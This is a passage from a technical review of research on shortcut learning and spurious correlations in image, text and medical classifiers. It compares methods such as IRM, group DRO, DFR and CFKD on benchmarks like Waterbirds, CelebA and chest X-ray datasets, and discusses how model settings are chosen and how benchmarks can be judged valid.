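| Held-back data from training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
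| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM leads by almost 12 points when researchers select models using the test domain, but has no lead when they select on held-back training data. The reason is clearest when the test domain is the one with reversed colours. In the held-back data, colour then predicts the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, so the most accurate model on that data uses colour. Selecting on that data therefore favours a penalty strength λ near zero, which makes IRM almost identical to standard training.

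The averages combine two easy cases and one hard one. In the easy cases, the hidden domain is one of the two where colour usually matches the label, so the training data combine the other such domain with the reversed one. Colour then predicts the pooled labels only 45% or 50% of the time, and standard training is unlikely to rely on it. An average of 52% is consistent with scores of about 73% in the easy cases and 10% in the hard one, where the reversed domain is hidden. By the same reasoning, if IRM reached the 75% ceiling in the easy cases, its average of 70.2% implies about 60% in the hard one. So IRM can avoid the shortcut, but a user needs data from the test domain to find the settings that make it do so.

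Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. They evaluated on the test domain 20 times only to see what was possible, and they don't consider this a valid way to compare methods. The roadblock scores on BAR appear to be the best of 25 combinations on the test set, so they would not be a valid basis for comparison by that standard.

The same problem affects methods that train without group labels but use them for validation. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training pictures. If the 19,867 validation pictures have the same proportions, about 170 show blond men. A setting that raised accuracy on them from 40% to 90% would raise average accuracy by only 0.4 points. A developer who chose settings by average accuracy would therefore reject it if it also lowered accuracy on everyone else by half a point.

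### What simple balancing achieves

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments to test whether elaborate methods do better than balancing the data. Four of the methods only balance the data, by subsampling or reweighting either classes or groups. Subsampling discards examples until every class or group is the size of the smallest, while reweighting keeps every example but draws the rare ones more often. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times.

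The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The right-hand column gives this figure minus the losses that Idrissi and colleagues reported when they chose settings by average accuracy instead.

| Method | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Subsampling by class | 69.6% | 45.2% |
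| Reweighting by class | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighting by group | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Every method loses more than 10 points without group labels in the validation set. JTT, which is meant to avoid the need for group labels, goes from slightly ahead of standard training to 3.5 points behind it. But Group DRO's lead over standard training grows slightly, from 7.0 to 7.7 points, and subsampling by group doubles its lead. Both of these methods need group labels for training, though, so a developer who can use them could hold back some labelled examples for validation. The result for reweighting by class is more useful to someone with no group labels, as its lead grows from 2.7 to 5.2 points.

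Well-chosen settings also greatly improved standard training. In experiments by Kuang and colleagues, standard training reached only 46% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA, nearly 28 points below JTT. On the same task, Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from standard training and 75.6% from JTT, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points for JTT. Most of the 28-point gap was probably due to poor tuning of the baseline for the worst group.

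Luck and settings can also affect scores more than the choice of method does. On CivilComments, the five best runs of reweighting by class scored between 52.6% and 68.3%, a range of 15.7 points. The best scores of all the methods on that dataset, excluding subsampling by class, lie within 11 points of each other.

The results of subsampling by group raise doubts about the benchmarks. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so the method keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training images. It still scored 89.1% on the worst group, the highest of the seven methods on that dataset. A network that starts from ImageNet weights evidently needs very few balanced examples to tell these birds apart. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the data that subsampling discards.

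MultiNLI was the exception. Group DRO scored 78.0% there, more than 8 points above every other method. Only about 7% of the training examples contain one of the negation words that serve as the cue, so the cue is rare in Kuang and colleagues' sense. Idrissi's team suspect that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation. Subsampling by group would leave about 9,100 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, and losing that much data would hurt the network far more than removing the correlation would help it. Group DRO can adjust its weights more gently.

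### Twenty methods on four kinds of shift

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest of the three comparisons, covering 20 methods, 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and more than 10,000 trained models. It also identifies which of four kinds of change each dataset contains. For example, if a model must tell circles from triangles, a spurious correlation means that red shapes are mostly circles. Attribute imbalance means that green circles and green triangles are both rare, and class imbalance means that triangles are rare. Attribute generalisation means that the test data contains blue shapes but the training data has none.

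They measure a spurious correlation by the normalised mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*,

2*I*(*A*; *Y*) / (*H*(*A*) + *H*(*Y*)),

where *I* is the information that one gives about the other and *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each. The value is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For equally common circles and triangles whose colour matches in 95% of cases, it is 0.71. If colour matches in 60% of cases, it drops to 0.03.

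Yang's team found a marked spurious correlation in only four of the 12 datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They classified MultiNLI and CivilComments as cases of imbalance instead, although researchers routinely use both to test methods for avoiding shortcuts.

Their main results are for the case where nobody knows the groups, either in training or in validation. Methods that normally work on groups then work on classes. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

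| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | ImageNetBG | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 70.1% | 52.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 77.0% | 60.1% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 78.2% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 74.4% | 66.2% |

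CRT and DFR (Deep Feature Reweighting), which both refit the last layer on balanced data, performed best overall. DFR gains 6.3 points on average over standard training, but the gain falls to 3.8 points without one set of chest X-rays. DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds is probably also due in part to the dataset's more balanced validation set, which DFR normally uses to refit the last layer.

LfF did worse than standard training on nine of the 12 datasets and better on only two. This matters for roadblocks because they also depend on a biased first network. Kuang and colleagues had predicted this kind of loss from their experiments on digits with weak or rare cues, and here it occurs on datasets that were not designed to produce it.

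Across all methods, Yang and colleagues found consistent gains for spurious correlations and class imbalance, little gain for attribute imbalance, and slight losses for attribute generalisation. On datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the data used to learn the features lowered it by 0.3. The gains on these datasets are therefore not evidence that a network has learned different features. For attribute imbalance, balancing the data for the features added 1.1 points, and balancing it for the last layer added none.

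Of the 12 datasets, ImageNetBG, which alters the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, is the closest to the ImageNet-9 test on which Niu and colleagues reported gains of about 4 and 5 points. The largest gain on ImageNetBG in Yang's comparison was 1.4 points, from CRT. This suggests that even a few points would be a good result on this kind of test, though it doesn't contradict Niu's roadblock result, because the networks and measures differ.

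Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. For example, a model can find more of the blond men in CelebA by answering "blond" more readily, but it will also mislabel more dark-haired people.

If the best method depends on the kind of shift, developers need a way to choose a method for each kind. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) examines whether a system can learn to select the algorithm. Experience with DomainBed suggests this may be difficult, because the choice requires some knowledge of how the test data will differ from the training data.

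### Choosing settings without group labels

Yang's team found a partial solution to the tuning problem: choose the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires only the ordinary labels. On six datasets, this method's worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points below that of an ideal choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing the model with the highest average accuracy. On CelebA, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

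Selecting models by worst-class accuracy works when the disadvantaged group belongs to a rare or difficult class, as blond men do in CelebA. It would work less well for the coloured shapes, where the two classes are equally common. A model that classifies by colour is right for 95% of the circles and 95% of the triangles, so its worst-class accuracy is 95% even though its worst-group accuracy is zero. A developer using this criterion would choose that model over one that classifies by shape and is right 94% of the time in every group.

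*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates the missing balanced data instead. It uses CLIP features to group each class's training pictures into clusters of similar images, then adapts Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce new pictures of each cluster. Some of these pictures go into the training set, with more for the rare clusters. Others form an artificial validation set in which all clusters, once near-duplicates are merged, have equal weight. As in DFR, the method then refits the network's last layer on this balanced set.

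To test the artificial set on its own, Luo and colleagues trained a network on the original pictures and refitted only the last layer. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Data used to refit the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Real pictures, balanced by group | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Generated pictures, three set sizes | 84.1–88.6% | 79.5–82.6% | 62.6–73.4% |

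The generated pictures beat the real ones by up to 20 points on CelebA (82.6% against 62.8%) but not on Waterbirds. Luo and colleagues suggest that the clusters capture finer differences among CelebA's portraits, whereas the four groups of Waterbirds already describe its artificial backgrounds well. But the 62.8% understates what real labelled data can do, because the comparison balanced the data only once and used no regularisation. The usual form of DFR, which repeats the balancing several times and adds regularisation, scores 88.3% on CelebA in the same paper, which is also higher than the generated pictures' score.

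The method can still be useful because, unlike real balanced data, the generated data don't require group labels. The complete version reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, where the paper lists LfF at 77.2% when tuned with group labels and 24.4% without. Users still have to choose the size of the generated set. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures, that choice changed the score by almost 11 points, and the smallest set did worse than no refitting. The method also relies on outside knowledge, since CLIP and the generator were both trained on huge collections of pictures, and it assumes that pictures with the same shortcut end up in the same clusters.

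### From synthetic changes to natural ones

A method can raise accuracy on unusual data simply by making the network better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and began with 78 models that had no special training for robustness. For these, accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of that test set, almost perfectly. They fitted a line to the relationship and defined a model's effective robustness as its distance from the line:

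ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new data, and β gives the accuracy on the new data expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. Suppose ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on the new data, and those that score 80% score 69%. If a training method raises a network's accuracy from 75% to 80% on ImageNet and from 63% to 70% on the new data, the network's effective robustness is only 1 point, because an ordinary model with the same ImageNet gain would have gained 6 of those 7 points.

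A model can lie above the line and still perform poorly, so the paper also reports relative robustness, which is the change in acc₂ that a method causes. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

By this standard, the roadblock test on ImageNet-9 looks better than some of the others. Accuracy rose on pictures with new backgrounds but barely changed on the unaltered pictures, so a generally better network can't explain the gain. The gain on ten ordinary ImageNet classes isn't evidence of robustness, because the test and training pictures came from the same source.

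Taori and colleagues then compared models' robustness to natural changes with their robustness to synthetic ones, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial examples. Models that resisted the synthetic changes had little or no advantage on ImageNetV2. The correlation in effective robustness was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

Adversarially trained models were one exception, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on tests that required the same answer across neighbouring video frames. However, their accuracy on the altered data was on average 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary ResNet-50s. Another exception was a combination of two augmentation techniques, which reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

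Training on much larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped on several natural datasets, and it worked unevenly. At best, it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures showed no gain. More of the same pictures didn't help either, since networks trained on a fraction of ImageNet were less accurate but lay on the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on the shifted datasets.

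It is unclear how far these findings apply to shortcut methods, because noise and fog differ from a cue that matches the label, and Taori's team had no ImageNet models trained with group DRO to include. The closest connection is to roadblocks, whose autoencoder mostly adds noise and blur to photographs. Taori and colleagues found that models trained with blur had no substantial effective robustness on newly collected datasets. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that blur alone produced the roadblock gains on photographs, although BAR and CelebA involve quite different shifts.

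Later work supports the general pattern. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* describes large drops in accuracy on WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets such as satellite images and tissue samples, even for methods that do very well on synthetic tasks. However, *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) finds that new test sets tend to contain more images that a network easily confuses with other classes, and that this accounts for much of the lost accuracy. Some of the loss therefore comes from harder images rather than from a cue that has stopped working.

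### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Taori and colleagues found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. This is puzzling if shortcuts matter, because a shortcut should raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it elsewhere, so the models that score best on familiar data should sometimes do worst on new data. One explanation is that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that most benchmarks don't change the data in a way that would expose them.

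They consider a test valid only if the spurious correlation changes enough between training and testing. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* makes a related argument that the correlation has to reverse rather than weaken slightly, or the cue has to become much noisier relative to the information it carries.

The digit dataset from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why. In the training data, colour predicts 85% of the labels and shape predicts 75%. Suppose colour still predicted 80% in new data. The shortcut would be weaker, but a model that uses colour would still beat one that uses shape. Anyone who ranked methods on this test would conclude that avoiding the shortcut does harm. The ranking changes only once colour falls below 75%. In the actual test data, colour predicts 10% of the labels, so the colour model fails badly and the shape model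 ranks first.

Colored MNIST with reversed colours therefore passes, but only because the training data lack such a reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this by adding a training domain where colour is also reversed, which brought accuracy on the reversed test domain much closer to accuracy on the others. A benchmark's validity depends on how its training and test data are paired.

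Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks built from natural data still show accuracy on the line, and they consider only a few well specified. To find more well-specified ones, they recommend looking for events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

If the natural datasets in DomainBed contain no harmful change in a shortcut, a method that avoids shortcuts has no advantage on them, and we should expect a tie. That wouldn't show that the methods work, only that these datasets didn't test them. A developer who expects the kind of change found in DomainBed, such as from photographs to sketches, still has no reason to prefer these methods to standard training.

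The objection applies much less to the comparisons by Idrissi's and Yang's teams. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA usually measures performance on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, so the cue's usual link to the label is already reversed. Some methods did beat standard training on this measure, which fits Salaudeen's account.

However, a dataset with clean labels could show accuracy on the line, and so fail the audit, yet still be a good test. The pattern should disappear if the shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy, as it does for the digits with noisy labels. But networks also rely on cues they don't need. For the red circles and green triangles with a few exceptions, a model that uses colour scores 95% on familiar data and one that uses shape scores 100%. If the colours are reversed at test, they score 0% and 100%. The shape model is better on both, although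 this is about as harmful a shift as one could design.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

Averaging over a benchmark can also hide a harmful shift. Suppose a weaker model scores 60% on one half of a test set and 50% on the other, while a stronger model scores 80% and 40%. The average rises from 55% to 60%, so accuracy on the line seems to hold, even though the stronger model does worse on the second half.

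In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to find subsets of widely used benchmarks where models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Some of these subsets each made up more than half of the test set. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to data from another, and searched for examples that the best models got wrong.

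Selecting examples by how models perform on them can easily produce a trend by chance. If the models' errors on new data were random, about half of the examples would happen to favour the weaker models, and a subset of only those examples would show a clear downward trend even though no shortcut caused it. Chance matters much less with thousands of models, but a more reliable safeguard is to check the trend on models that weren't used to select the examples.

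Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If some pictures of wolves are labelled "dog", a better model will recognise more of the wolves and so be marked wrong more often, which is the pattern the search looks for. Even a consistent theme in the subset wouldn't rule this out, because annotators can make the same mistake on many similar pictures.

ImageNet-A, another precedent, contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it, while among stronger models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The selected pictures reflected ResNet-50's own weaknesses more than any lasting difficulty. OODSelect uses many models, which should reduce this problem, but its subsets could still depend on what those models have in common, such as their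 architecture or pretraining.

There are also reasons to take the subsets seriously. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the examples in them are related in meaning, which random errors would not be. According to MIT IMES, the team also separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing spurious correlations with hard pictures. In any case, difficulty alone would lower the accuracy of all models and wouldn't normally make the better ones do worse than the rest.

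A subset that covers half of a benchmark is also too large to dismiss as a rare case, and a hospital or company whose data resembled it would do better with a model that has worse reported results. The team has released the subsets, so other researchers can test shortcut methods on them. A method that avoids a harmful cue, using settings chosen before anyone looks at the subsets, should beat a well-tuned standard network on them.

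## Tests on medical data and in new hospitals

Medical data comes closest to a real-world test of methods for avoiding shortcuts. Researchers have found medical models using shortcuts that nobody planted in the data, and they can test a model at other hospitals, on patients and equipment that weren't in its training data. But examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer are often scarce, which makes it harder to correct a model and to check that the correction worked.

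Some documented cues reflect where a patient was treated. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from hospital-specific markers, which worked because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Other networks recognised cancer in tissue samples by the staining patterns of a particular scanner or laboratory. Cues can also reflect the care a patient has already received. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a network that used safety blankets in CT scans as evidence of a fracture, because the hospital gave the blankets to inpatients.

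### A gap between men and women

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays more accurately for one sex than for the other. Researchers balanced the data between men and women and altered the parts of the X-rays that differ by sex, but neither change closed the gap. Weng and colleagues (2023) concluded that physical differences between the sexes, the first explanation considered, were probably not the cause.

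Olesen and colleagues (2024) then found that chest drains and heart monitor wires were more common in the X-rays of one sex, and that the model used them to predict disease. A chest drain is a tube that removes air or fluid from around the lungs, so it usually means a doctor has already found the problem. When the researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the model was equally accurate for men and women.

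Balancing the test data showed the cause of the gap but didn't change the model, which still relied on the drains. Such a model is likely to do worst on patients who have the disease but no drain yet, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

### Balancing the wrong groups

Alloula's team built a controlled version of this case to see which groups a developer should balance. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and the cue was a pacemaker. The pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other. The team set up the same pattern in handwritten digits, CelebA and online comments, with another attribute in place of sex.

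With standard training, overall accuracy was 89.8% on X-rays with the same correlations as the training data, with a gap of 11.6 points between the sexes. Accuracy fell to 65.9% on test images where the pacemaker was unrelated to the diagnosis.

Balancing the data by sex would not close the gap, because men and women already make up half the images each. The pacemaker would still match the diagnosis in 87.5% of images. Balancing the four combinations of diagnosis and pacemaker lowers that figure to 50%.

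The table shows the lower of the two groups' accuracies and the gap between them. The groups are the two sexes in one dataset and are defined by the second attribute in the other three. Each figure is an average over all four datasets and two methods, group DRO and drawing the same number of examples from each group.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap |
|---|---|---|
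| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Cue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue, label and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing the cue that caused the gap between the sexes was therefore the best way to reduce it. Balancing by sex as well as by cue and label helped a little more, because four in five of the exceptions to the cue come from the same sex, and balancing by cue and label alone doesn't correct that.

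To explain the pattern, Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the balanced test data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two started at 0.527. Balancing by sex left it unchanged, balancing by cue and label reduced it to 0.113, and balancing by all three reduced it to zero. Across the datasets and the two methods, the correlation between this divergence and test performance had a magnitude of 0.73 to 0.97.

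Including two further methods that change the network or its features, the experiment had 16 combinations of method and dataset. Grouping by the second attribute did worse than standard training in 10 of them. The largest loss was 0.14 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. For the two methods in the table, though, the average loss from grouping by sex is about one point, which is within the variation between runs. The missed gain of seven points or more was a larger loss.

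Random groups usually made the results worse too, and the team advises against using these methods when nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the problem. The team thinks poorly chosen groups may partly explain why such methods often did no better than standard training in several comparisons, including one by Zong and colleagues (2023).

Group DRO and resampling began to lose accuracy only when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, and even then they did better than standard training. The harder requirement is knowing which cue to label. Hospitals routinely record a patient's sex but may not record whether an X-ray shows a drain.

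### Training in some hospitals and testing in others

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, tested whether methods designed for unseen domains help a model trained at some hospitals work at others. They compared standard training with seven alternatives, including IRM, group DRO and CORAL, on two kinds of data.

The first was a set of intensive-care records for 30,680 patients across the United States. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours of records whether a patient would die in hospital, as 11.5% did. The models were trained on data from hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on data from those in the South. The second was four public collections of chest X-rays, with about 650,000 images in total. Two American collections were used for training, a third for validation, and PadChest,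 the only one from outside the United States, for testing.

The scores are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results with settings chosen on data from the training hospitals:

| Task | Standard training | Range of the seven alternatives | Trained at the test site |
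|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.856–0.876 | 0.852 |
| Eight findings on X-rays | 0.862 | 0.794–0.857 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 | 0.600–0.756 | 0.841 |

No alternative beat standard training except on pneumonia, where CORAL led by 0.038. But standard training's score varied more than that between runs (standard deviation 0.053).

The intensive-care result provides little evidence about the methods, because a model trained elsewhere did at least as well in the South as one trained on southern patients. Zhang and colleagues also found that enforcing invariance more strongly could lower accuracy on these records.

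For pneumonia, a network trained on PadChest's own images scored 0.12 higher than one trained on images from the American hospitals, so the transferred network had room to improve. A hospital with enough labelled data may therefore get better results by training its own model, although that model will learn the hospital's own shortcuts.

### What a new hospital can show

A test at a new hospital shows how well a model works on that hospital's patients, which is what the hospital needs to know before using it. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because many other things also differ between hospitals. The patients may be older or sicker, the scanners may be different, and doctors may label the same image differently. In the four X-ray collections, the share of images labelled as pneumonia ranges from 1.3% to 7.4%, which could reflect different patients, different labelling or both. The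 drop on PadChest includes the effects of all these differences, as well as the effect of any shortcut that stopped working.

Similarly, if a training method raises accuracy at a new hospital, it may have made the network less sensitive to the scanner without reducing its reliance on drains.

A model can also pass the test while using a shortcut. If the new hospital puts drains in diagnosed patients too, a model that relies on drains will do well there. Testing in more hospitals wouldn't help if they all follow the same practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that standard training may be adequate for a model used only in large American hospitals, because shortcuts common to those hospitals will continue to work.

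To attribute a drop or gain in performance to a particular cue, researchers have to label the cue at the new hospital and compare patients with and without it, as Olesen and colleagues did with drains. Labeling takes expert time, and the most informative group of patients may be very small.

### Adding a false clue to patient records

Zhang and colleagues also added cues of known strength to the intensive-care records. One was an extra entry in each patient's record that usually matched the outcome in the training regions but only 10% of the time in the South. The validation group consisted of patients with no recorded region. For them, the entry matched the outcome 50% of the time and so carried no information.

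The table gives AUROC in the South. The "best alternative" is the highest of the seven scores, chosen after the results were known, so it overstates how well the methods perform.

| Cue matches outcome in training | Standard training, tuned on training regions | Best alternative, same tuning | Standard training, tuned on validation group | Best alternative, same tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
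| 60–80% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 40–60% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

A network that never saw the added entry scored about 0.87. With the strongest cue, and with both methods tuned on the training regions, the best alternative to standard training scored 0.400, which was almost 0.1 higher than standard training but still worse than guessing. When the cue was weak, networks trained the standard way largely ignored it, so there was nothing to gain from the alternatives.

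Tuning mattered more than the choice of training method. Tuning standard training on patients for whom the cue was useless raised its score from 0.305 to 0.678, about four times the gain from the best alternative method. A hospital that can obtain even a small validation set from a different setting may gain more by tuning on it than by changing the training method.

In another experiment, the team shifted the patients' recorded weights up or down according to whether they died. The methods did better when the size of this shift varied more between the training regions. With a moderate average shift, increasing the variation raised the score of standard training from 0.388 to 0.556 and that of the best alternative from 0.440 to 0.655. This fits the theory behind IRM, which relies on such variation between environments.

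The researchers also created a correlation between gender and death by leaving patients out. In the Midwest sample, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died, while in the South sample, 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. Standard training scored 0.766 when the records omitted gender and 0.652 when they included it. The best alternatives scored 0.782 and 0.657, respectively. No method was both fairer and more accurate than standard training.

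Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added cues may be easier to avoid than real ones because each is a single, simple variable with a very strong effect. Real hospital data may contain many weaker cues that are hard to separate from the signs of disease. Hospitals may therefore see smaller gains than the modest ones on the altered records.

### Five corrections with few exceptions

Delzer and Bender came closer to isolating the shortcut. They trained networks on small, heavily biased sets of images, tried to correct them with five methods, and tested on images from the same sources with enough examples of every group. Two of their five datasets are medical:

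- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. The researchers used images from two hospitals, one of which produces pinker images than the other, and made the hospital match the diagnosis.
- Follicles contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs mature. The task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size is a natural shortcut.

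The other three are Squares and two versions of CelebA. Squares is a synthetic set in which the network must judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the background. In one version of CelebA, the task is to recognise smiling and the cue is the opacity of an added watermark. In the other, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender.

Every dataset except Follicles came in two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, the cue was uninformative in one class and had the same value in 98% of the images in the other. The rarest groups had eight training and two validation images. Follicles was too small to resample, so the researchers used it unchanged.

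Two of the methods are familiar: group DRO and DFR, which refits only the last layer. Two others work on the network's internal features. Both start by estimating a direction *v* in the features that goes with the cue. P-ClArC replaces each image's features *a* with

*a* − *v*(*v* · (*a* − *z*)),

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average for images without the cue. Every image then has the same value along the cue's direction. RR-ClArC keeps the features free to vary, but adds a penalty when the network's output changes along that direction.

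All four of these methods need group labels. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs a teacher instead.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

A counterfactual is a version of an image with the smallest realistic change that makes the network change its answer. If a network has learned to tell circles from triangles by colour, the counterfactual of a red circle may be a green circle, which the network classifies as a triangle. A teacher, such as a doctor, then looks at the new image. If the teacher thinks it is still a circle, it goes into the training set with the label "circle". If the shape has changed to a triangle, the image is thrown away.

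The remaining images keep the core feature but reverse the cue, a combination the training set lacks. CFKD adds them to the training set and retrains the network. Because CFKD generates these images itself, it can work even when the original data contain none like them.

CFKD resembles the roadblock framework, which also uses a biased network's predictions to decide how to alter an image, but it guards against two problems that roadblocks can have. The first is tiny changes that fool the network without altering the visible cue. CFKD makes its changes with an image generator and a smoothed copy of the network, which is meant to prevent this. The second is changes to the core feature, which the teacher catches. However, CFKD needs the teacher to supply knowledge that the training data lack, while roadblocks need no teacher.

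In the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. It evaluated four counterfactuals for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 for most of the datasets. In practice, a doctor would have to do all, or at least a good share, of these evaluations.

### Results with true group labels

The table gives the average of the accuracies in the four groups. A network that used only the cue would score about 50% on the symmetric versions.

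| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
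| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine tests and second in two more. It was the only method that helped much on blond hair, where the cue is gender, which is made up of many smaller features.

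CFKD's lead comes almost entirely from the non-medical tests. It averages 86.4% on the squares and portraits, compared with 79.1% for RR-ClArC, but on the three medical tests the averages are 79.3% and 78.7%. Group DRO has the highest worst-group accuracy averaged over the medical tests, at 65.4%, and CFKD has the lowest of the five corrections, at 49.6%. The uncorrected networks average 33.1%.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD didn't raise average accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not work out why. The generated tissue images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the signs of cancer had changed.

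Bender helped develop both CFKD and the program that generates its counterfactuals, and both researchers worked on a 2025 paper about CFKD. The study is therefore an independent test of the other four methods but not of CFKD.

The conditions also suited CFKD better than two of the methods it was compared with. DFR normally uses images that the network hasn't trained on, but here, except on Follicles, it had only 32 images, which the network had often already memorised. That left almost no errors to correct, so the network's last layer barely changed. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. Delzer and Bender chose these restrictions so that every method would start from the same network and data, and a hospital that can't collect more images would also have to reuse training images for DFR. On the other hand, they ran CFKD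 mostly with its default settings and searched much more widely for good settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

All the networks were small ResNet-18s trained from random weights, so the results may not carry over to the pretrained networks that developers usually use for medical images.

### Choosing settings with two images

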